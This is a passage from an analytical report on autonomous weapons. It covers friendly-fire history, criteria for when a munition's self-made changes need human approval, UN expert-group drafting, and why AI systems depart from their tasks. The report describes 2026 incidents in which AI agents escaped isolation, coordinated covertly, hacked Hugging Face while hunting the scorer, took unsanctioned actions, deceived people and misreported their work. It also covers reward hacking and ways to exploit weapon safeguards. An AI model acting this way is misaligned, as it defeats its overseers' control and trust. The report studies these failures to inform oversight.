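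Hawley gives a different account of the launch. He writes that after the Tornado incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. When a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference, an officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. If this is right, the new safeguard failed because the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, that taking the launchers off standby would let the system fire on its own.

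Hawley's paper is a personal account, and it differs from the official summary on who or what decided to fire. He also writes that an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if the command rejected the recommendation.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, blamed a broader mismatch between the system and the war. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alerts alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alerts would have been wrong. An operator who knew this would have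 had good reason to question an alert, even from a system that almost never misclassified an aircraft.

### What the armed forces changed

The British inquiry recommended, among other things, closer coordination between the people who planned airspace and those who used it. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry also wanted every aircraft to test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and wanted a cockpit warning that worked for every type of failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

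After the second incident, the US air force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there often isn't time to ask permission to intercept a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, fixing the identification system, improving information sharing between air-defence units and setting up protected corridors for returning aircraft.

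The army later added checks to its firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, using situations like those of 2003. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the army hadn't made training much longer and still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992, so he may be inclined to see the incidents as proof that he was right, but both official inquiries also criticised how the army had taught crews to trust the system.

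### Evidence from recent wars

Friendly fire of this kind still happens. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both crew members ejected safely. The ship also nearly hit another aircraft, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributed the two events to many problems, some of them systemic. TWZ had earlier examined the strain that Red Sea deployments put on the crews who direct ships' weapons. The case is good evidence that a trained crew with advanced sensors can still misidentify a friendly aircraft, but not that a weapon chose its own target.

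Confirmed cases of weapons selecting and striking targets without human involvement are hard to find. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it described as programmed to attack without a data link. The panel didn't establish that any of them had selected and struck a target without human involvement. In Ukraine, some drones can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link, but if a pilot chose the target first, they fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The wreckage may look the same whichever mode the drone was in, so investigators would probably need its settings and logs, which an army at war has little reason to publish.

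## When a system has changed its own task or rules of engagement

Even with complete logs, investigators would have to decide which entries record a change the system made to its own task or rules of engagement. A loitering munition may adjust its speed and heading thousands of times in a 90-minute flight, and no commander could approve each adjustment. A munition sent to attack radars has clearly changed its task if it starts attacking bridges, but many cases are less obvious.

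### Four levels of change

A system can make changes at four levels. The lowest is how it carries out the task, including its route and speed. The second is which target it chooses within the approved profile, such as the nearer of two matching radars. The third is the mission parameters, including the area, the search time and the profile itself. The highest is the goal of the mission and the rules of engagement, which determine why and when the system may use force.

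Autonomous weapons by definition choose their own targets within a profile, so a rule against self-made changes can't forbid that without forbidding the weapons. But it matters which choices the commander left to the weapon. According to a UN transcript, when the UN experts were discussing which systems to cover, one delegation argued that the essential question was who determined the target, not exactly when that decision was carried out. The commander in the radar example let the munitions choose the target. If she had picked one radar on one hill, a munition that switched to an identical radar in the next valley would override her decision.

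The same action can therefore belong to different levels. Altitude is usually a detail of flying, but it becomes a mission parameter if the commander sets a minimum to keep the munitions clear of her own helicopters. The levels show which changes deserve attention, but not which ones need fresh approval, meaning a new decision by a person with the authority and information to make it.

### What the commander assessed

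A workable criterion is whether the change permits a target, place, time, number of attacks or degree of force that the approving commander did not assess. Let *A* be the set of courses the attack could take that she assessed before launch. Each course specifies which objects the munitions strike, where, when, how often and with how much force. Let *P* be the set of courses that the system's current settings permit. The system stays within her approval as long as *P* ⊆ *A*, meaning that she has assessed every course it may now take.

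She doesn't have to consider each strike separately. If she has considered the effects of the munitions hitting a radar of this type anywhere in the 20-by-20-kilometre square at any time in the 90 minutes, *A* includes strikes on radars she has never heard of. A change can need approval even if the search area stays the same size. If the system moves the square five kilometres east, the square now includes a strip of land that nobody checked.

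The table applies the criterion to eight changes, assuming that the commander approved no exceptions before launch.

| What the munition does | What this adds to the attack she assessed | Fresh approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a new route inside the square | Nothing, unless her assessment relied on the old route | No |
| Attacks another radar of the same type | Nothing, if she approved the type and not one particular radar | No |
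| Attacks a missile launcher beside the radar | A new type of target | Yes |
| Searches for 15 minutes longer | A new period of time | Yes |
| Lowers its recognition threshold in fog | Objects that could not have triggered a strike before | Yes |
| Attacks the source of jamming | A new type of target and a new reason to use force | Yes |
| Accepts a new task from another munition | Whatever the new task adds | Yes, unless she had already assessed that attack |
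| Aborts a strike because civilians have appeared | Nothing | No |

A launcher is a military objective by nature, and the commander might welcome its destruction, but she assessed only the harm from hitting radars, and a launcher full of missiles can explode far more violently than a radar. In early September 2026, Israel proposed a less strict rule, under which the experts would rule out only those changes to mission parameters that would violate IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. Under that wording, the munition could attack the launcher if the strike was lawful. However, somebody would have to judge that before the strike, and the munition would be acting alone. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS affirms that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

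Searching for an extra 15 minutes adds comparatively little risk of a wrong strike. If the number of encounters rises in proportion to the search time, the ten munitions will have about 233 encounters with civilian look-alikes instead of 200, and the chance of at least one wrong strike will rise from 33% to 37%. But the extra time could also endanger the commander's own troops. The munition has stored the 90-minute limit without her reason for choosing it, which may be that her troops will enter the square in the 95th minute.

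Lowering the recognition threshold is harder to classify, because the target is still nominally a radar. Suppose the tested error rate of one in 500 depends on a camera that scores how closely each object resembles a radar vehicle. In fog, real radars score lower, so the system lowers the score it requires. If the scores of civilian look-alikes follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.88 standard deviations above their average accepts one in 500 of them. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 standard deviations accepts one in 100, which raises the chance of at least one wrong strike in 200 encounters from 33% to 87%.

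If fog lowered the scores of radar vehicles and look-alikes equally, the new threshold would only restore the old balance, as the designer might argue. But fog also hides the details that distinguish a radar vehicle from a truck, and only tests in fog could show how large each effect is. Unless the commander had those test results, she did not assess this attack.

A munition that responds to jamming with force attacks the jammer whether or not the commander planned to. A military jammer is a military objective, but it might be outside the square, next to a clinic, or across the border of a country that isn't in the war. The munition could instead change frequency or fly out of range, which would not add a target.

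Messages between munitions must be judged case by case, because the ten may legitimately divide the radars among themselves. If one munition reports a matching radar and a closer one attacks it, the commander has already assessed that strike. If the message sends a second munition to the same radar, the force used there doubles, and she may have assessed a strike with only one warhead. If the message orders an attack on a bridge, the receiving munition must reject it, because another munition has no authority to approve anything. The receiving munition could act on the message if the other were relaying an authenticated order from the commander.

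### Narrowing the task, and when to abort

If a system only removes options, *P* shrinks, and everything left in it is still in *A*. This is the main reason to treat narrowing differently from widening. The law also treats them differently, since Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sometimes requires an attacker to cancel a strike but never to strike an additional target. And when a munition does not strike, the disadvantage usually falls on the side that launched it, whereas an extra strike puts other people at risk.

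The criterion excludes courses of events that the commander never assessed, but narrowing can still make the bad ones she did assess more likely. For example, a munition confined to a smaller area may repeatedly pass the same objects that resemble its target, which gives it more chances to attack one by mistake.

A munition might also narrow its limits and later restore them. If it loses satellite navigation, pulls back from the edge of the square, and returns when the signal is restored, it is using permission it already had. The case is different if it calls off a strike because an ambulance has stopped beside the radar, then tries again ten minutes later. The commander approved that strike, but without knowing about the ambulance. Norway reminded the experts that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires reassessment as circumstances change. Unless the commander had planned for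 a second attempt, the munition should wait for a person to decide.

Aborting an attack can itself be dangerous. Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return beyond which people can't abort an attack, but that an autonomous system's onboard intelligence can abort "at any point of the authorized operation". A diving munition can't always do this safely. Suppose it dives vertically at 50 metres per second and can turn with a radius *R* of 150 metres. It needs 150 metres of height to pull out, so in the last three seconds it will hit the ground whatever it does. If it starts to pull out at a lower height *h*, it will land *R* − √(*R*² − *h*²) from the radar. Starting at 100 metres, it lands about 38 metres away, where it could hurt people who would have been safer if it had kept diving.

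An abort rule needs to specify the lowest height at which the munition can still abort safely and a safe place for it to go. In air defence, aborting can be the more dangerous choice from the start, because an interceptor that breaks off lets the incoming missile reach the people the interceptor was protecting. An enemy who learns the rule can also exploit it, perhaps by parking a fake ambulance beside each radar.

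### Modes approved in advance

Sometimes there is no time to get new approval. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds and a person probably couldn't intervene meaningfully. The people in charge can prepare for this by approving alternative modes before launch. Some anti-aircraft missiles, for example, have long had a mode for homing in on jammers. If a commander approves such a mode for her munitions and has assessed the places where jammers might be, a munition that switches to it is not changing its own task or rules of engagement.

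Israel and China were concerned that the experts' clause on mission parameters would hinder this. Israel's delegate argued that lawful updates can occur within predefined legal and technical constraints without a person's involvement during the operation. China's delegate feared that the clause might imply constant human control and rule out reliable human authorisation of the system. Their concern was reasonable, since a person can approve a change in advance as well as during the flight. But advance approval works only if she can assess what she is approving. She can assess a mode that lowers the recognition threshold in fog to one tested value, but not one that lets the system choose whatever value produces enough matches.

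Someone who has approved each mode separately has not assessed every combination of modes, and ten modes that can each be on or off produce 1,024 combinations. If one mode doubles the number of encounters and another doubles the error rate, either alone raises the expected number of wrong strikes from 0.4 to 0.8, but together they raise it to 1.6. The commander can avoid much of the work by assessing the most permissive combination and forbidding anything beyond it.

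She also has to consider what will trigger each mode. An enemy might use smoke to imitate fog, or place a jammer beside a clinic to draw the munitions there.

### "Significantly", "substantially" and "material"

The experts' most direct attempt to deal with changes a system makes to itself was in the December 2025 draft, which recommended that states ensure a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at an online consultation in January 2026 were uneasy about the word "significantly". A few also pointed out that AI systems are continuously updated, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after modifications. In September, Human Rights Watch described the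 clause as an assurance that "only a human" can change the system's target and mission parameters, which is stricter than wording with a qualifier.

A change can be significant because it is large or because it has large effects. Adding 15 minutes to the search makes it 17% longer, which may not matter over an empty sea but could be disastrous if friendly troops are about to arrive. The same December draft uses "significant" better elsewhere, where it recommends reviewing modifications that have "a significant impact" on targeting functions or anticipated effects. Under that wording, a small modification with serious consequences would qualify.

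Small changes can also accumulate. If a system lengthened each side of its square by 1% every minute, no single step would look significant, but after 90 minutes the square would have six times its original area (1.01¹⁸⁰ ≈ 6). Each change therefore has to be measured against the limits a person last approved, not against the system's own latest version.

Safety margins already allow for the small boundary shifts that occur when a munition re-estimates its position. If the programmed boundary is 580 metres inside the approved one, a one-metre shift doesn't permit a strike outside the approved area. Supporters of a qualifier can fairly say that nobody wants a munition to request approval for each such shift, but with this margin it wouldn't need to, even without the qualifier.

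By early September, the clause provided that the mission parameters could not be "substantially modified" unless a human executed or authorised the modification. The revision had also dropped the phrase "while active in an operational context", so the clause would more clearly cover changes that a system made between missions. Denmark welcomed this deletion and the United Arab Emirates supported the new wording, but the United States still found the clause problematic in both practice and law.

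On 3 September the chair replaced "substantially" with "material" because he thought the old word had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", according to that day's United Nations transcript. Lawyers often call a fact material if it could have affected somebody's decision. On that reading the new word is an improvement, because it focuses on the commander's judgement, but it also encourages judgement in hindsight. After a successful strike on a launcher, the commander will probably say that she would have approved it. A record of her assessment before launch is much harder to revise than her later account.

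### Türkiye's understanding of the clause

The clause seems to have remained until the closing session on 4 September, because Türkiye then recorded its understanding that functions within previously authorised parameters are still allowed. Its examples, according to the United Nations transcript, were "self-protection and navigation". No other delegation spoke when the chair invited further comments, but that doesn't make Türkiye's understanding an agreed interpretation.

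Türkiye's understanding is easy to accept for navigation but less straightforward for self-protection, because a munition can protect itself by attacking whatever threatens it as well as by turning away or changing frequency. The more natural reading of Türkiye's wording is that self-protection is one example of a function that must stay within authorised parameters, so the munition may attack a jammer only if a person has authorised jammers as targets. If self-protection were instead a permission in its own right, the munition could attack anything that threatened it. Its targets would then depend on the enemy's behaviour, and no commander could assess them before launch.

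### Orders too broad to exceed

Both Türkiye's understanding and the experts' clause compare what the system does with what a person authorised. But a commander can authorise far more than she has assessed. Suppose she orders the munitions to attack "any military equipment in the region, for as long as necessary". A munition that moves on from radars to launchers and then to army trucks is still performing its original task, choosing targets within its profile as an autonomous weapon is supposed to do. It complies with a rule against self-made changes, although nobody can foresee what it will hit.

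If *O* is the set of courses that her order permits, the system satisfies the experts' clause as long as *P* ⊆ *O*. The stricter criterion requires *P* ⊆ *A*. The two criteria give the same result only if she has assessed every course in *O*. If she hasn't, the attack exceeds her assessment from launch, and she is responsible because the system has changed nothing.

Such an order can increase the danger far more than many changes a system makes itself. If the order lets the munitions roam over a region so large that each meets 200 civilian look-alikes instead of 20, the chance of at least one wrong strike rises from 33% to about 98%, assuming the same error rate and independent errors. The unauthorised 15 minutes raised it only to 37%.

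The Geneva drafts did little to prevent overly broad orders, because they did not set values for the limits. In its August working paper, the ICRC warned against losing the detail they did contain. China wanted to remove the references to scale, duration and geographical scope and keep only the types of targets, arguing that different battles call for different measures. A commander could then name a type of target and set no other limits, so the system would have fewer parameters to change.

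Norway and Nigeria asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which his latest suggestions had dropped. Norway said that requiring some kind of reauthorisation once the system reached the limit would be a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. Reauthorisation would help with broad orders because a person would have to review the operation even if the system had not changed its task or rules of engagement.

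Pakistan found a similar weakness in another paragraph, under which people would exercise control "provided they determine" that using the system would comply with IHL. Its delegate objected that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making that determination in good faith, even if it could not constrain what the system then did.

The existing ban on indiscriminate attacks probably covers the worst of these orders, but a rule against systems making their own changes could encourage milder versions. A commander whose munitions must get approval over a jammed link has a good reason to authorise everything beforehand. To check for this, her superiors could ask her before launch to name some military targets in the area that the munitions could detect but that her order forbids them to attack. This is easy if she has ordered an attack on one type of radar, since she can name the launcher beside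 it, but hard if she has ordered an attack on any military equipment in the region.

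## How AI systems come to depart from their assigned task

Comparing a system's behaviour with what its commander assessed can show that it exceeded her approval, but not why. AI researchers have studied the causes for about a decade, first in video games and simulated robots and more recently in software agents built on language models. Five causes matter for weapons: a reward for the wrong thing, a learned goal that matches the intended one only in training, learning that continues after the system is fielded, a language model interpreting an order too broadly, and interaction among many systems. Each leaves a different sign that testers can look for.

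### Rewards for the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes with it. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, the system finds a way to earn the reward without producing the intended result.

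In the best-known example, from 2016, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet its score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, describes many similar cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

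A reward can also set a weapon's conditions for attack without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers train the software that decides when a munition dives, giving it 10 points for destroying an air-defence radar and deducting 100 for destroying a civilian transmitter. If *q* is the probability that the target is a radar rather than a civilian transmitter, a dive scores 10*q* − 100(1 − *q*) points on average. Holding fire scores zero, so diving has the higher average score whenever *q* is above 100/110, or about 91%. The commander never approved that threshold and may not know it exists. If the simulator contains no civilian transmitters, the penalty never applies, and training never favours holding fire.

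The usual sign of specification gaming is a score that keeps rising while a separate measure of the intended result does not. Testers can also look at the highest-scoring runs, which in the boat's case showed that it wasn't racing.

A widely repeated example of this mechanism is a thought experiment about a military drone. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that it "killed" its operator, who sometimes refused it permission to attack, and that when its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower instead. After news outlets reported this as a real simulation, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, which the air force had never run. He still considered the outcome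 plausible. The story illustrates a badly chosen reward but is not evidence of how any drone has behaved. Rewarding only approved strikes would remove the drone's incentive to attack the operator, but might give it an incentive to mislead the operator into approving them.

An incident in July 2026 provides much better evidence, although it involved software agents and no weapons. These agents were language models that could run programs, examine the results and keep working on a task for hours or days. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

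OpenAI considers cheating on the tests a primary driver of the incident. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, compared with 22% if the agents had discussed all tasks equally. Some tasks were probably impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, give a slightly different account of the motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents were looking mainly for information about the automatic scorer, and less for the answers themselves. They ran an AI classifier on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It detected an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' attempts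 in 89, so the two motives overlapped heavily.

Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores. A system can therefore depart from its task to pursue a reward that doesn't exist, and engineers who examine only the actual reward won't foresee it.

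### Goals that match only in training

Even when the reward is right, a system may learn the wrong goal from it, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a system to play a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward had not favoured the first goal over the second.

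In ordinary distribution shift, a system becomes less competent when conditions change. Here it remains competent but pursues a different goal, which is more dangerous in a weapon. A munition whose seeker fails in fog may miss everything, but one that has learned the wrong goal will still fly well and hit the target it selects.

If the military radar was also the strongest signal in every training scene, one system might learn to attack military radars and another to attack the strongest signal. Both would make no errors in 1,497 test encounters if the test scenes had the same pattern. Testers have to separate the two features, for example by placing a weak military radar beside a powerful civilian one. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but engineers can only separate features they have thought of.

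In a related experiment from 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system alongside an expert partner that visited coloured spheres in the correct order. The system learned to follow its partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the system kept following, even though it was losing points.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which trains some of its agents to work in teams. In rare cases, agents without any team tools found their own ways to communicate during training, and OpenAI believes that this behaviour generalised from the team training. If so, the agents learned to cooperate with other agents in general, when OpenAI had wanted them to cooperate only with those assigned to the same task. The outside investigators didn't examine this hypothesis.

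### Learning after the weapon enters service

A weapon that keeps learning in service can move its target profile a long way in steps that each look harmless. Suppose a seeker accepts signals within 20 megahertz of a stored frequency. After each match, the software moves the stored frequency 5% of the way towards the accepted signal, so that the profile keeps up as enemy radars age or their operators retune them. If the accepted signals are all at the upper edge of the range, each match moves the stored frequency by one megahertz. After 41 matches, the new range no longer overlaps the original one. The weapon now attacks only things that the commander's original profile excluded, even though every signal fitted the profile when the seeker accepted it.

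The seeker has treated its own matches as correct examples. If one of them was a civilian transmitter, similar mistakes become more likely. An enemy could also cause the drift deliberately by transmitting a series of decoy signals, each slightly further from the original frequency. A munition that destroys itself cannot use the adjusted profile on a later mission, but software could collect recordings from each mission and adjust the profile for the next batch of munitions.

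Engineers can detect the drift by running every version of the seeker on the same set of recorded signals. If a new version accepts a recording that the approved version rejected, the profile has changed.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not learning in service, because OpenAI was evaluating them at the time, not training them. But OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also increased during training. Further training can therefore make a system more likely to exceed its limits while its developers think they are only making it better at its job. We don't know whether this happens to a seeker that learns in the field, which has far fewer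 actions to choose from.

### Orders that a language model reads too widely

A language model can take an order in ordinary words and work out steps that the order doesn't mention. This is useful because every order leaves something out, but the model may fill the gap with an action that the officer would have refused. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to plan the munitions' missions and tells it to "make the corridor safe for tonight's flight". The model might select the air-defence radars as targets, but it might also select the power station that supplies them, or the phone masts that spotters could use to report aircraft. Reviewers can look for steps whose only justification in the plan is that they are useful, and ask which words in the order permit them.

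In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model in its cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited, and the agent took it to achieve the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

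On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its own systems during a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts alone don't show that Mythos 5 is more prone to such actions, because the models may have made different numbers of runs. AISI said it was not aware of any real-world harm.

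Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, according to Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Errors in the set-up had also led some agents to conclude wrongly that the task had no solution within its scope. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but the severity still surprised it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that some agents tried to deceive real people without being instructed to, which AISI called "a by-product of pursuing the task".

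The Hugging Face attack suggests that clearer orders alone would not keep AI systems to their assigned task. The agents' instructions made clear that they should use only one specified flaw in each program and would fail if they used another approach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but that in the cases examined, such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Even if a headquarters wrote a perfect order, it would still need something outside the model to enforce it.

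OpenAI had trouble with the same property in a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026 ahead of a planned October release. The model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also failed at times to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

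The model had improved in another respect, in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Armed forces would face the same trade-off. They would want a munition that keeps searching when an enemy jams it, but rewarding persistence could also make it less likely to stop at a limit.

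Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra varied with the test. OpenAI says that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services that a target relies on, more often than previous OpenAI models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings could be correct, since a model may behave better on most tasks and worse on one dangerous kind. In that case, an average over ordinary tasks would be a poor basis for trusting it with weapons. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

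### War games

War games come closer to military decisions, though they simulate the choices of governments rather than of single weapons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a language model run eight imaginary countries that could negotiate, arm or attack. All five models they tested escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones have not been obviously more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three recent models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Models used battlefield nuclear weapons in nearly all the games, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

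This is alarming as strategy, but it isn't evidence that models break their rules, because the researchers had put nuclear strikes on the list of permitted actions. The games are better evidence about overly broad orders, because they show what a model may do with permissions that a human leader would hold in reserve. To test whether models obey rules of engagement, researchers would have to forbid some useful attacks and count how often the model orders one anyway.

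### Many systems acting together

Several systems can together produce behaviour that nobody assigned to any of them, because each responds to the others' output as well as to its surroundings. In the Patriot shootdown of April 2003, operators mistook matching reports from two batteries for independent confirmation. Munitions that share reports could make the same mistake much faster.

Suppose each munition that wrongly reports a target makes the others slightly more likely to report one, so that each false report leads on average to *r* more. One initial error then produces an average of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … false reports in total, or 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than one. The total is 1.25 when *r* is 0.2 and five when *r* is 0.8, although the latter would be somewhat lower in a group of only ten. If *r* reaches one, the error tends to spread through the whole group. Testers who fly one munition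 at a time can measure how often it makes the initial error, but they cannot measure *r*.

The Hugging Face incident is the largest documented case of unplanned interaction among AI agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent with an apparently impossible task found it could leave messages where others would find them, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. About 1,200 eventually used it, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in five days.

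The agents then divided up the work. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack gathered pace on 11 July, when 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly took part.

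OpenAI describes a case in which an agent that was planning to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it shouldn't, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had approved it. The equivalent in a group of munitions would be one munition accepting a new target because another had sent it a message in the form of an order. In the logs, a sign of this problem is a task or permission that investigators can't trace back to a person.

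A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email a real person for access to data. But hundreds of others carried on despite the refusals, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The investigators describe the limits of their account at length. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information. They had so many records that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents involved had run on that same model, and it made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Their message counts are probably sound, because they had the board's records and checked them against the agents' own logs, but their descriptions of why particular agents acted deserve less confidence.

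### How much of this applies to weapons

These agents were general-purpose systems working inside computers. They could write programs, choose among countless actions and run for days. Many fielded weapons lack these abilities. A radar seeker takes in a signal and outputs a score, and it can't select a bridge as a target because none of its outputs represents a bridge. The table lists what each cause requires.

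| Cause | What it requires | A munition with a fixed radar seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the wrong thing | Software trained by trial and error to choose actions | Not affected if engineers wrote its attack rules by hand |
| Goal that matches only in training | A learned system that chooses actions | Has no learned goal, but a learned recogniser can rely on the wrong feature |
| Learning in service | Updates from data gathered after fielding | Not affected while its software stays fixed |
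| Order read too widely | A language model that plans or interprets orders | Not affected |
| Interaction among systems | Messages that change what other weapons do | Affected only if the munitions exchange them |

The rates from the 2026 tests don't carry over to weapons either. The developers and testers had deliberately removed safeguards to find out what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it puts around the model in ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same kind of test. That suggests that outside controls can help greatly, and that a rate measured in one set-up is weak evidence of the rate in another.

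In one respect, however, the tests resemble the use of autonomous weapons more than most uses of AI do. The agents were assigned to break into software, and they departed from that task by breaking into other software. An autonomous weapon is also assigned to attack, so it can exceed its limits by taking the same kind of action against a different target.

The evidence that AI systems depart from their assigned task is strongest for control software trained by reinforcement learning, which some military designs would use. In August 2020 the US research agency DARPA held a simulated dogfight in which such a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It won partly through head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. In 2023 DARPA and the air force flew a modified F-16 under AI control against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board. These trials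 show that learned software can fly a combat aircraft, and the dogfight shows that it may adopt tactics human pilots are trained to avoid, but neither trial shows an aircraft changing its own task.

Interaction effects could arise in a swarm even if each member were simple, and the risk would grow if members could assign each other targets. But munitions that can exchange only a position and a signal type have much less opportunity to pass on a new goal than the Hugging Face agents, which could write each other any message.

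The evidence that anyone is putting a general-purpose language model in charge of a weapon is much weaker. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that the Pentagon carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the label in September. The dispute suggests that the department wants to keep the option open, but it doesn't show that any such weapon exists.

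A munition's small processor couldn't run one of these models, but a headquarters could, and might use it to choose the area, target profile and timing for simple munitions. If the model set those limits too widely, the munitions would still stay within them, and an onboard monitor would detect nothing wrong. Someone would have to catch the error before launch, or while the model was still revising the plan.

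Operators may have little time to stop a system that departs from its task. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and used a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Ten munitions with a 90-minute search time would have finished their attack by then.

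## Approving changes and reviewing the weapon again

Operators may not be able to stop a system in time once it exceeds its limits, so it is safer to make the system wait for approval before changing those limits. During a mission, the commander may have only minutes to decide. Approval takes much longer when engineers want to change the weapon itself, by updating its software, retraining its seeker, storing a new target profile or letting it learn in service. Those changes need new tests and often a new legal review.

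### A request in mid-flight

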